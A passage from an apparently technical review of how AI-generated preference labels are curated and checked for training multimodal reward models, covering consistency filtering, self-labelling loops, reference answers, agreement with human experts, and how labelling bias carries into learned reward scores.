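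After each round, the researchers merged the new data with the old and trained a new reward model. They then used that model to repeat steps 2 and 3 on the merged data, and trained once more. This second screening applies the model to labels it was just trained on, so its predictions are likely to match them. Training for a single pass over the data limits memorisation but does not make the check independent.

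The researchers tested the results on three benchmarks: VL-RewardBench, with 1,247 pairs; Multimodal RewardBench, with 4,711; and MM-RLHF-RewardBench, with only 170. The last comes from the team behind the human-labelled MM-RLHF dataset.

| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, list scores only | 355K | 74.7% | 76.4% | 77.1% | 76.1% |
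| + added good and bad answers | 405K | 75.6% | 77.2% | 79.4% | 76.9% |
| + separate scores must agree | 337K | 77.7% | 78.8% | 81.2% | 78.7% |
| + human-labelled picture pairs | 470K | 79.1% | 79.3% | 84.7% | 79.4% |
| + five open datasets, uncurated | 942K | 77.9% | 74.2% | 92.9% | 75.5% |
| Loop, first round | 869K | 82.1% | 79.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Loop, second round | 929K | 83.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% | 80.5% |

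Requiring the two passes to agree removed 17% of the pairs and raised the reward model's overall accuracy by 1.8 points, or about 110 more benchmark pairs judged correctly. This is unusually direct evidence for consistency filtering because it measures the effect on the trained reward model, not just on the labels.

Adding the open datasets without curation doubled the size of the corpus but lowered overall accuracy from 79.4% to 75.5%. Adding them with curation raised it to 80.5%. Curation only reduced the data from 942,000 pairs to 929,000, so most of the five-point difference between the curated and uncurated versions probably came from corrected labels. The ablations don't separate the effects of the reversals in step 1 from those of the relabelling in step 3.

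The five points overstate what the loop adds, however, because a developer could leave out the open datasets. Two rounds of curation and 459,000 extra pairs gained 1.1 points over the starting corpus alone. Accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, which supplies 77% of the test pairs, did not change. Nearly all the gain came from VL-RewardBench, which takes some of its questions from WildVision and VLFeedback, two of the sources behind the added data. Zhang and colleagues removed overlapping samples, but training on other samples from those sources may still have helped.

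This kind of filter also can't remove text-only shortcuts. Almost all of POVID's labels are correct, so a reward model would agree with most of them, and the pairs would stay in the corpus even though their wording reveals which response is preferred.

The reward model, trained only on filtered labels from GPT-5.2, scored 78.7% on the three benchmarks, while GPT-5.2 itself scored 74.1% as a judge. GPT-5.2 had reference answers when it labelled the corpus but not when it judged the benchmarks, which may explain much of the difference. A reward model can therefore be more accurate than the model that labelled its training data, when that model judges without reference answers.

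The reward model also improved results in practical use, though unevenly. Using it to choose the best of four answers raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score on LLaVA-in-the-Wild, a test of open-ended questions about images, from 74.6 to 86.6, compared with 79.4 using Skywork-VL Reward. The same method raised the stronger Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on MM-Vet only from 57.8 to 58.7. In a DPO test, pairs chosen with the DT2IT-MRM reward model raised LLaVA-OneVision's score on LLaVA-Wilder from 60.9 to 73.3, compared with 63.1 for Skywork-VL Reward.

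### The same amount of data from other sources

Zhang and colleagues also compared their GPT-5.2 corpus with four existing datasets. For each, they trained one reward model on the existing dataset and another on an equally large random sample of their corpus, before adding the picture pairs or running the loop.

| Dataset and size | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Overall |
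|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF, 50K | 51.2% | 75.7% | 94.7% | 71.2% |
| DT2IT-MRM, 50K | 75.9% | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.5% |
| RLAIF-V, 83K | 77.9% | 71.9% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| DT2IT-MRM, 83K | 76.3% | 79.1% | 76.5% | 78.5% |
| VLFeedback, 317K | 63.4% | 74.9% | 81.8% | 72.7% |
| DT2IT-MRM, 317K | 77.9% | 79.1% | 80.6% | 78.9% |
| MMPR v1.2, 337K | 70.9% | 64.4% | 73.5% | 65.9% |
| DT2IT-MRM, 337K | 77.7% | 78.8% | 81.2% | 78.7% |

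The comparison with MM-RLHF is the most interesting because people ranked its answers. Training on MM-RLHF gave 71.2% accuracy overall, compared with 77.5% for the synthetic labels. The model trained on MM-RLHF was also near chance on VL-RewardBench. On MM-RLHF's own benchmark of 170 pairs, however, the human labels did better, with 94.7% accuracy (about 161 pairs) compared with 77.1% (about 131) for the synthetic labels.

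The two corpora differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labels, so this comparison can't establish whether people or GPT-5.2 give better labels. MM-RLHF's answers come from a fixed set of models, and the stronger ones often win, so a reward model can learn to recognise their style. That would help on a benchmark built the same way and fail elsewhere. The human labels may also reflect standards that GPT-5.2's labels miss, which would help on the same benchmark too. Only relabelling the same pairs could separate these explanations. The comparison does show that a reward model's ranking can depend heavily on whether the test has the same origins as the training data.

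The loop seems to have weakened whatever MM-RLHF's labels contributed. The uncurated mixture scored 92.9% on that benchmark and the curated one 89.4%. The difference is only six pairs, but it points to a risk in using reward models to override human labels, because the filter can't distinguish an annotator's carelessness from judgment the reward model hasn't learned.

The size of the corpus mattered much less than the choice of corpus. Increasing the number of DT2IT-MRM pairs from 50,000 to 337,000 added 1.2 points overall. Gains from training on more VLFeedback data, labelled by the much older GPT-4V, had not levelled off in this way, although that experiment trained a generative model and used different tests.

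### ConsistRM: agreeing with one's own past labels

A reward model can also supply its own labels. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, did this for text with generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers and then name the better one. The model judges each pair eight times. A verdict for the first answer counts as −1 and a verdict for the second as +1. The label for that round is

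label = sign(average of current verdicts + average of past labels).

Suppose five of the eight verdicts favour the first answer, so their average is −0.25. If three of four past labels favoured the second answer, their average is +0.5. The sum is +0.25, so the label stays with the second answer even though most current verdicts oppose it. The three verdicts that match the label earn a reward of +1, and the other five earn −1. If the sum is zero, the pair earns no reward in that round. The researchers also gave a bonus of 0.1 to matching verdicts whose critiques most resembled the others.

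They compared this with reinforcement learning on human labels, using the average accuracy on five text benchmarks:

| Training of Qwen3-8B (2026) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Human labels | 72.5% |
| Majority vote of current verdicts | 71.7% |
| ConsistRM | 73.5% |
| ConsistRM without past labels | 70.4% |

ConsistRM did slightly better than training on human labels. Without the past labels, the model ended up no better than before training. Over 320 training steps, the share of the model's labels that matched human ones rose from 80.25% to 91.5%. Removing the remaining mismatches and retraining hardly changed the average (73.3%).

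These results depended partly on human labels. Liang and colleagues first removed the pairs on which all eight verdicts matched the human label, which a developer without human labels could not do. The model had misjudged each remaining pair at least once, so training had more to correct.

This method also has difficulty correcting persistent errors. It uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each sample's reward with the average reward for the same prompt. If all eight verdicts and all the past labels are wrong in the same way, every verdict earns the same +1, so the reward does not push the model towards the right answer.

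### When a filter confirms its own mistakes

The main danger in all these loops is that the reward model reinforces its own biases. For example, in 100 pairs where the longer answer is worse, the labelling model might get 40 wrong. A reward model that has learned to favour length might agree with 35 of the wrong labels but only 30 of the 60 right ones. Keeping only the labels it agrees with would then raise the error rate in this group from 40% to 54%. The next reward model, trained on those labels, may favour length more strongly. Overall accuracy can still improve if the filter removes enough scattered errors elsewhere, so measuring only the average may miss the problem.

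*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides clear evidence of such spirals in text-only mathematics. Three Qwen3 models trained on the majority answer from their own samples improved at first, then got sharply worse. The majority answers had been getting less accurate before the fall, so the models were learning from more and more of their own mistakes. Leaving out the wrong labels kept training stable, which ties the collapse to those labels rather than to reinforcement learning itself.

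*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports a similar pattern across methods that reward a model for its own confidence or consistency. These methods strengthen the model's existing preferences, which helps as long as its more confident answers are more likely to be correct. However, every method in the study eventually failed, whatever its settings. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), describes safeguards such as updating the teacher slowly or removing uncertain labels. These safeguards reduce the problem, but the rewards still come from the model's own answers.

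ConsistRM avoided collapse and its labels became more accurate over its fairly short training. Two differences may explain this. Its labels were about 80% right at the start, and the past labels slowed any drift. The poor result without the past labels is consistent with the evidence from mathematics.

A fixed filter from outside the loop is safer, but the model can still inherit the filter's bias. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed a simple case in which a statistical model generates data, a verifier accepts or rejects each point, and the model retrains on the accepted points. The verifier has its own estimate of the truth and accepts points close enough to that estimate. Filtering can improve the model in early rounds by removing noise, but in the long run the model converges on the verifier's estimate, including any bias.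 A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges, but the model still converges on the same estimate.

Consistent with the theory, an image generator in their experiments trained on 500 handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds with filtering and deteriorated badly without it. The proof covers linear regression with a fixed verifier, while DT2IT-MRM retrains its filter each round, so the proof helps identify the risk but does not predict how that system will perform.

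The best multimodal evidence that collapse is not inevitable comes from Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*. They trained Llama-3.2-11B to judge answers about images using only its own output. For open-ended questions, the model inserted errors into one answer. For short-answer questions, it sampled 16 responses, and the most common answer became the preferred one if it appeared at least five times. The model then judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers trained it on the judgments that picked the intended winner both times.

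After four rounds, the model's average across VL-RewardBench's categories rose from 38.3% to 53.8%, and its average on Multimodal RewardBench rose from 49.9% to 53.9%. Labels based on the most common answer worked better than labels based on the known correct answer, partly because they yielded more training examples. The gains were uneven. Reasoning on VL-RewardBench peaked in the third round, safety hardly improved, and accuracy on captions from one varied image collection fell from 58% to 52%.

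The share of data that passed the filter rose from 19% to 43% over the same period. Agreement alone is weak evidence of accuracy, so the case for real improvement depends on the outside benchmarks. The same is true of DT2IT-MRM. Its two rounds showed no sign of collapse, but two rounds are too few to rule it out.

DT2IT-MRM's main safeguard is to send disputed pairs to other models. This doesn't catch wrong labels that its reward model accepts, because those pairs are never disputed. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a text-only project, guides a similar loop with human labels, which can add corrections that no model in the loop would make.

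### What reference answers can prevent

A reference answer also adds information from outside the loop. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) measured how much this can help, in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*. In November 2026, they had three models grade 4,530 text answers to questions about solar-cell research, with correct answers calculated from a database.

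| Grading model | Wrong answers accepted, with reference | Without | Right answers rejected, with reference | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.1% | 11.1% | 2.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.3% | 45.7% | 16.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0% | 58.0% | 7.3% | 22.4% |

Giving Claude passages from the research literature instead of the correct answer hardly helped. These questions are close to a best case for reference answers, because many required figures from dozens or hundreds of papers, which no model could check by reading a few passages. Most questions about a picture are easier to check without a reference answer. The models also graded single answers rather than comparing pairs, so the results are not error rates for preference labels.

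References help only if the labelling model uses them. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told models to grade by the reference provided. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Older labelling models may therefore grade by their own answer when it conflicts with the reference, which is when the reference is most needed.

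DT2IT-MRM's instructions warn GPT-5.2 that "the standard answer may contain errors" and tell it to write its own answer and compare the candidates with that. This protects against mistakes in the source datasets. But if GPT-5.2 misreads the picture, it may repeat the mistake in its own answer and then reject a correct candidate. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that models using their own answers as references judged better where their answer was right and worse where it was wrong. None of DT2IT-MRM's ablations removes the reference answers, so how much they contributed is unknown.

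For open-ended requests, a stronger model can write the reference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that such references helped 11 open models judge text more accurately, whichever frontier model wrote them. The reference can correct a weaker labelling model, but it also passes on the stronger model's mistakes.

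## How far synthetic labels agree with people and experts

In the VLFeedback check, GPT-4V agreed with volunteers on 76% of pairs, as often as the volunteers agreed with each other. Whether GPT-4V labels as well as a volunteer depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the agreement rate.

### From agreement to accuracy

Call the output that most people would pick, if many people judged a pair, the majority choice. Suppose each person picks it with probability a, and people's errors are independent. Two people agree when both pick the majority choice or both miss it, so

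agreement = a² + (1 − a)², which gives a = [1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)] / 2.

With 76% agreement, the square root is √0.52 = 0.72 and a is 0.86, so each person matches the majority on about 86% of pairs. The agreement rate is lower because an error by either person can cause a disagreement.

If a volunteer picks the majority choice with probability a and a model picks it with probability m, the model agrees with one volunteer on a × m + (1 − a) × (1 − m) of pairs. GPT-4V agrees with a volunteer on 76% of pairs and a is 0.86, so m is also 0.86. Under these assumptions, GPT-4V picks the majority choice as often as a volunteer does. A model could agree with people more often than they agree with each other, since one that always picked the majority choice would agree with a single volunteer on 86% of pairs.

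The calculation also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose people always agree on half of the pairs and agree only 52% of the time on the other half. Overall agreement is still 76%, but each person matches the majority on 60% of the hard half, which gives an accuracy of 80% across all pairs. In the extreme case, people are unanimous on 52% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and accuracy is 76%. An agreement rate of 76% is therefore compatible with any accuracy from 76% to 86%.

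Measured agreement also depends on how many people produce each human label. If three people who are each 86% accurate vote on a pair, their majority is right about 95% of the time. A model that is also 86% accurate agrees with that majority on 82% of pairs, compared with 76% when the label comes from just one of those people. The same model can therefore look better in a study that uses panels than in one that uses single annotators.

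Independence of errors is the weakest of these assumptions. Suppose the aim is factual accuracy, a person is right on 80% of pairs, and a model is right on 70% because it misses everything the person misses and more. They agree on 90% of pairs. A second model that is right on 80%, with independent errors, agrees with the person on only 68%, so the less accurate model looks much better. Something like this could easily happen if people and the model both favour long answers or overlook the same small details in a picture.

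Two sets of labels with the same agreement rate can also affect training differently, because scattered errors partly cancel out while a single model's consistent errors do not.

### Easy and hard pairs in VA-Judger

In *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) used agreement rates to decide which pairs a model could label. They were building a reward model for generators that produce video and matching sound together. One model described about 10,000 short clips from YouTube, Bilibili, films and television, and another rewrote the descriptions as prompts. The researchers then generated new clips from about 9,000 of these prompts.

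The 4,390 easy pairs each combined a clip from a weak generator, Ovi, with one from a stronger generator, usually LTX-2. The 9,146 hard pairs each combined two clips from the same generator, with only the random seed changed. The labelling model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored both clips in a pair from 1 to 10 on five criteria: match with the prompt, fit between sound and picture, audio quality, video quality, and completeness.

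Gemini agreed with people on 80% of a sample of 200 easy pairs and 60% of a separate sample of 200 hard pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers used Gemini's judgments for the easy pairs and had people label all 9,146 hard ones. At 60% agreement, Gemini's labels would have differed from the human labels on about 3,700 of the hard pairs.

This was a sensible decision, but the 60% agreement rate is hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues did not report how often people agreed with each other. If two people would agree on 60% of such pairs, Gemini is as accurate as a person, and each matches the majority of people on 72% of pairs. If two people would agree on 75%, a person matches the majority on 85% of pairs and Gemini on only 64%. In the first case, the money would be better spent on several human labels per pair than on replacing Gemini's label with one person's.

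The reward model trained on these labels picked the human choice on 66.0% of 250 new hard pairs, compared with 54.8% for Qwen3-Omni, the model it was trained from. The human labels therefore contain a pattern that a model can learn. But even annotators who agreed with each other on only 55% of pairs could have produced labels that are 66% predictable, so the result does not show that the annotators were much more reliable than Gemini.

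| Pairs (2026) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Omni, untrained | VA-Judger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% (200 pairs) | 63.3% (400 pairs) | 76.3% (400 pairs) |
| Hard, same generator | 60% (200 pairs) | 54.8% (250 pairs) | 66.0% (250 pairs) |
| Five generators absent from training | – | 55.0% (500 pairs) | 63.4% (500 pairs) |

Gemini's figures come from different samples, so small gaps between the columns could be due to chance. The drop from easy to hard pairs appears in all three columns.

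Gemini also matched people's reasons less often than their choice of winner. The annotators had marked which of the five points decided each hard pair, and Huang and colleagues had Gemini write full comparisons for these pairs. They kept a comparison only if it followed the format, picked the clip the annotator preferred, and scored that clip higher on every point the annotator had marked. 4,436 comparisons passed. If Gemini wrote one per pair and again matched the human choice on about 60%, roughly a fifth of the comparisons that picked the preferred clip failed on the reasons or the format.

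Seven common automatic measures of picture quality, sound quality and synchronisation could not replace either kind of label. They agreed with people on 50 to 57% of the 1,150 test pairs, and combining them raised agreement only to 58.7%.

### Questions about images

For answers to questions about images, agreement varies at least as much with the kind of question. Yasunaga and colleagues tested three leading models in December 2024 on the 5,211 pairs of *Multimodal RewardBench*:

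| Category | Pairs | Source of the correct label | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General correctness | 623 | Three annotators | 62.6% | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| General preference | 654 | Three annotators | 67.8% | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| Knowledge | 630 | Answer key and subject experts | 73.9% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | 514 | Answer key and experts | 68.6% | 68.9% | 67.6% |
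| Coding | 582 | Existing datasets | 65.1% | 55.5% | 62.1% |
| Bias | 508 | "Unclear" is always right | 76.8% | 94.5% | 74.8% |
| Toxicity | 500 | Existing dataset | 60.6% | 58.2% | 58.8% |
| Short visual questions | 1,200 | Answer key | 85.6% | 87.2% | 87.2% |

Only the first two rows measure agreement with people who compared two full answers, and the models did relatively badly on them. They did best on short visual questions, where the wrong answer is just a wrong option or number. For a corpus of long descriptions, accuracy is therefore likely to be closer to that in the first two rows than to the overall 72%.

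The human figure for comparisons of two answers is 0.75, the rate at which three annotators did not disagree when they could call either answer better or the two about equal. The models had only two options and were compared with the majority label, so the human and model figures are not directly comparable.

The test pairs are also clearer than those in an ordinary corpus. Yasunaga and colleagues dropped a pair if the three annotators all disagreed or if most of them called the answers equal. For knowledge and mathematics, they sampled ten responses per question and dropped questions on which all ten were right or all ten were wrong.

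The bias questions need separate treatment because a model can score close to 100% on them without being good at comparing answers. A typical question shows a person and asks whether they are rich or poor. The correct response is always that you can't tell from the picture, so the model only has to learn that one rule. The researchers could not release the toxicity pairs for licensing reasons, so safety scores on the public version of the benchmark cover only the bias questions.

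Later models do much better overall. In the tests by Jwa and colleagues described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on about 86% of 1,000 pairs from this benchmark and GPT-4.1 on about 81%. Some of that gain may come from categories that resemble the bias questions, so these averages are weak evidence about preferences between two good answers.

### Generated pictures

A second version of the benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench 2, includes pairs of generated and edited pictures. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, report these agreement rates with its human labels:

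| Labelling model | Generated from text | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% |

The newest model in the table is the best, but it still picks the picture people rejected in about a quarter of pairs.

How often people agree about generated pictures depends heavily on which pairs they compare. The ImageReward annotators agreed with each other 65% of the time. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared pictures from a generator before and after training on precise instructions, and agreed on 83.8% of pairs. Gemini 3 Pro's 74.4% falls between these rates, so judging a labelling model's result requires the human agreement rate on the same pairs.

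### Edited pictures

An edited picture is harder to judge than a generated one, because the labeller has to check that the requested change happened and that nothing else changed. Two teams built benchmarks for judging edits in 2025, and both named theirs EditReward-Bench.

In *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had experts rank sets of five edits of the same picture and turned the rankings into 3,072 pairs, leaving out ties. The edits came from 11 models and covered 13 kinds of task. The labelling models scored each edit separately, and the edit with the higher score in each pair counted as the model's choice.

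| Labelling model (2025) | Followed the instruction | Left the rest unchanged | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 66.9% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.3% | 56.0% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.3% | 60.2% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.0% | 43.5% | 62.1% |

All four models were worst at noticing unwanted changes, but the method counts tied scores as errors, which is probably why Qwen2.5-VL-72B did worse than chance. Consistent with this explanation, GPT-5's overall accuracy rose from 73.0% to 75.5% when it used a scale of 0 to 25 instead of 0 to 10, since a finer scale produces fewer ties.

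Asking the models to compare two edits directly avoids much of this problem. In *GEditBench v2*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested direct comparison and separate scoring with four models on both versions of EditReward-Bench, swapping the order of the edits at random. Direct comparison matched people's judgements more often on instruction-following, visual quality and unwanted changes. The earlier GPT-4 Vision experiment with generated pictures favoured separate scores. The newer result is a better guide to which format to use for edited pictures because it covers more models and more recent ones.

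Jiang and colleagues also built a test of 3,506 expert-labelled pairs that measures only whether a model can pick the edit that better preserves what should stay the same. GPT-5.1 agreed with the experts on 76.9% of the pairs, and PVC-Judge, a model with 8 billion parameters, agreed on 81.8%.

Much of PVC-Judge's training data came from measurements instead of a model's labels. For an edit to one object, a program located the region that should change and measured how much the rest of the picture had changed. Inside the region, the measurement depended on the task. If the instruction was to change a colour, for example, the program compared only lightness, so that the new colour did not count as damage. When a program can measure what the label is meant to record, it may give better labels than a strong general model.

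The other EditReward-Bench gives much lower figures. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *EditReward*, chose 500 groups of edits, favouring those with close human scores, and had three experts rate each group. A model had to get every relation in a set of two, three or four edits right:

| Labelling model (2025) | Two edits | Three edits | Four edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.8% | 11.3% | 1.4% |
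| GPT-4o | 45.7% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5 | 57.5% | 38.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.6% | 39.9% | 12.2% |

GPT-5's scores of 57.5% on this benchmark and 75.5% on the other are more alike than they look, because guessing gives different scores on each. Guessing on two edits gives only 25.8% here, presumably because a model also has to recognise ties, while guessing on the other benchmark gives 50%. GPT-5 is therefore 43% of the way from guessing to a perfect score on this benchmark and 51% of the way on the other.

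The last column matters for corpora such as VLFeedback, where a labelling model judges four outputs at once. Even GPT-5 got all the relations right in only about one in eight sets, so a full ranking of four close edits will usually contain at least one mistake.

For comparisons of two edits, Wang and colleagues list 72.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, which would be a large improvement on GPT-5. But their figures may not all have been scored the same way. On GenAI-Bench, another set of edited pictures, they list 73.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Wu, Jiang and colleagues list 57.0%. Leaving out ties could explain the gap.

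On ImagenHub, a third set of edits with human ratings, two people's ratings have a rank correlation of 0.418. The correlation with human ratings is 0.416 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.409 for GPT-5. A labeller could exceed the human figure, which Wu and colleagues call a practical upper bound, because noise in both people's ratings lowers it. If the noise is independent, a rater with no noise would correlate with a single person at about √0.418, or 0.65. Gemini 2.5 Flash may therefore be as good as one human rater on these edits and still be far from the best possible labeller.

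Higher agreement with people does not guarantee a better reward model. Luo, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 score the same training data and trained a reward model on each set of scores. GPT-5 was five points more accurate as a labeller, but the reward models were 63.8% accurate with GPT-5's scores and 63.7% with GPT-4.1's. An image editor trained with the GPT-4.1 reward model did slightly better than one trained with the GPT-5 reward model, whether GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 judged the results. Luo and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4.1's wider spread of scores, which separates good edits from bad ones more strongly during reinforcement learning. The differences are small and come from one comparison, but they are a reason not to choose a labelling model on agreement alone.

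### Crowd workers, trained annotators and experts

A labelling model that agrees with volunteers may not agree with people who know the subject or have more time. The best multimodal evidence of what less expert checks miss comes from the knowledge and mathematics questions in *Multimodal RewardBench*. Subject experts read responses with correct final answers and found flawed reasoning in about 40% of them, which the researchers discarded. Checking only the final answer would have missed these flaws. The responses came from 2024 models, so the share may be lower today.

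Text-only data gives a more direct comparison. Jha found that in the MultiPref dataset, experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of items even when each group agreed among itself. A labelling model that perfectly matched the crowdworkers on those items would contradict the experts on all of them, and a check against crowdworkers wouldn't reveal the disagreement.

Careful human labels can also make a model look worse. Luo, Wang and colleagues had two experts discuss each set of edits until they agreed on a ranking. In a controlled study, a single pair's rankings matched the majority of the whole expert pool more than 97% of the time. GPT-5 matched the final labels on 75.5% of pairs for overall quality, over 20 points lower, whereas GPT-4V and the VLFeedback volunteers appeared to be level.

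Part of this difference comes from how the studies measured agreement. Individual volunteers make many errors, which lower the human figure and bring it closer to the model's. Discussion removes many of those errors, so the remaining disagreements are more likely to be the model's mistakes. Discussion may also let one expert persuade the other, and scoring edits separately lowered GPT-5's score, so the true gap is probably smaller than 20 points.

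Even trained annotators disagree with one another. Those who worked for Wu, Jiang and colleagues rated edits on a four-point scale, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.67 on how well the edits followed the instruction and 0.60 on visual quality. Alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it treats a one-point difference between ratings as a smaller disagreement than a three-point difference. As with the labelling models, the annotators' agreement depended on what they were judging.

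Paintings are a harder test of expert judgment because there is no instruction to follow and no factual answer. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, 15 specialists judged 150 Chinese paintings, five for each of three genres. They made 45,900 judgments, comparing pairs on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. On average, the ranking from one expert's comparisons ordered 78.7% of pairs the same way as the ranking from their group of five. This slightly overstates agreement because the group includes that expert.

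The researchers then had several models score each painting and compared the results with the combined expert scores:

| Model (2026) | Flower-and-bird | Figures | Landscape | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.744 | 0.688 | 0.807 | 0.746 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.669 | 0.698 | 0.732 | 0.700 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.492 | 0.622 | 0.487 | 0.534 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.492 | 0.568 | 0.453 | 0.504 |

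These are rank correlations, so Gemini's 0.746 does not mean that it agreed with the experts on 74.6% of pairs. To measure how well the experts agreed with each other, the researchers repeatedly split each group of five in two and ranked the paintings from each part's comparisons. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.836. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation is somewhat lower and the smaller models' are much lower, although the models were compared with the combined scores of all five experts rather than with part of a group.

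The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because they scored one painting at a time while the experts compared pairs. When Qwen3-VL-8B compared pairs, its average correlation rose from 0.504 to 0.638. Gemini might also improve. But the choice of model matters more than the format. A developer who tested Gemini against painting experts, then labelled a corpus with GPT-5.4 Mini to save money, would get much worse labels.

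Evidence is thinnest in fields where a wrong label could do the most harm, such as medicine. *Multimodal RewardBench* includes medicine among the 30 subjects in its knowledge category but reports a single score for all of them. GPT-4o's accuracy of 72% covers subjects that also include accounting, biology and history, so a developer cannot tell from it how well the model judges two descriptions of an X-ray. Anyone using a model to label medical images would need to have clinicians check a sample of the labels.

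### How filtering shifts a corpus towards easy pairs

Consistency filters keep more easy pairs than hard ones, so the kept labels agree with people more often than the labelling model's answers do overall. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 easy pairs and 1,000 hard ones, and a single answer from the model matches people at the rates Huang and colleagues found, 80% and 60%. An order filter keeps 90% of the easy pairs and half of the hard ones. The formula from the section on consistent errors then gives the agreement on the kept pairs:

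| | Pairs | Kept | Agreement, single answer | Agreement, kept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 | 900 | 80% | 83.3% |
| Hard | 1,000 | 500 | 60% | 70.0% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,400 | 70% | 78.6% |

Filtering raises agreement from 70% to 78.6%. Most of the increase comes from better labels within both the easy and hard groups. If the corpus were still half easy and half hard pairs, agreement would be 76.7%. The other 1.9 points come from the change in the mix, since easy pairs now make up 64% of the corpus.

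The 78.6% figure also excludes the 600 discarded pairs, on which the model does no better than chance. It is accurate for the labels in the finished corpus, but it overstates how well the model judges the kind of pairs the developer started with.

People agreed with 83% of Omni-RRM's final labels, but this was measured after the filter had discarded between 10% and 29% of pairs. If a fifth of all pairs were discarded and their labels would have matched people's half the time, agreement on the original set would be about 76%. This is a rough estimate, because one of the models had scored many of the discarded pairs as ties, and people might have called some of them ties too.

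Some pipelines remove hard pairs on purpose. Luo, Wang and colleagues dropped groups of edits that GPT-4.1 had scored similarly from their training data, because the edits in such groups are hard to tell apart. Benchmarks that leave out ties and split votes similarly remove pairs that human annotators found hard to separate. If a developer filters the corpus and then checks it on such a benchmark, both steps favour pairs with a clear winner, and the result can be much better than the model's performance on close pairs.

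This matters because reward models often have to rank outputs from one generator, like the hard pairs in VA-Judger. In the example above, the 78.6% applies to a mix that is nearly two-thirds easy pairs, but the model's single answers match people on only 60% of the pairs that the reward model will mostly face. To measure the gap, developers can draw the sample for human checking before they run the filter, and report agreement separately for pairs from one generator and pairs from two.

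## How labelling errors become biases in the reward model

Random labelling errors weaken the signal in preference labels, but more data can make up for them. Systematic errors are worse because the reward model learns them. If the labelling model favours a feature such as length, the reward model learns to favour it too, and more data only makes it learn the bias more precisely.

### Random and systematic errors

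Let p be the probability that an accurate labeller prefers output A to output B. If each label then flips at random with probability e, A wins with probability

(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = (1 − 2e) × p + e.

With p = 0.8 and e = 0.2, A wins 68% of the time, and the score gap the reward model learns falls from 1.39 to 0.75 points. A still scores higher. The errors preserve the ranking of any pair as long as e is below one half, because A's win rate rises with p and stays at 0.5 when p is 0.5.

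Random errors make labelling more expensive because a developer needs more labels to measure a preference equally well. For close pairs, the number of labels rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate, so an error rate of 0.2 requires about 2.8 times as many.

Now suppose the labelling model favours a feature f with weight b. If r is the score that would reproduce people's preferences, the log-odds that the model picks A are

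[r(A) − r(B)] + b × [f(A) − f(B)].

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with r + bf in place of r. The training loss is therefore smallest when the reward model's score equals r + bf, up to a constant for each prompt. More data brings the learned score closer to r + bf rather than to r.

For example, suppose people favour the shorter of two answers by 0.4 in log-odds, so they pick it 60% of the time. The labelling model adds 0.6 to the log-odds of the longer answer because of its length. The longer answer now leads by 0.2 and wins 55% of the time, so the reward model ranks it higher. This bias could reverse the ranking by changing as few as 15% of the labels. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels would change more of them, but the shorter answer would still win 56% of the time.

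### What filtering does to the learned scores

Reversing the order cancels position bias but, as shown earlier, not length bias, so the longer answer still leads by 0.2 on average.

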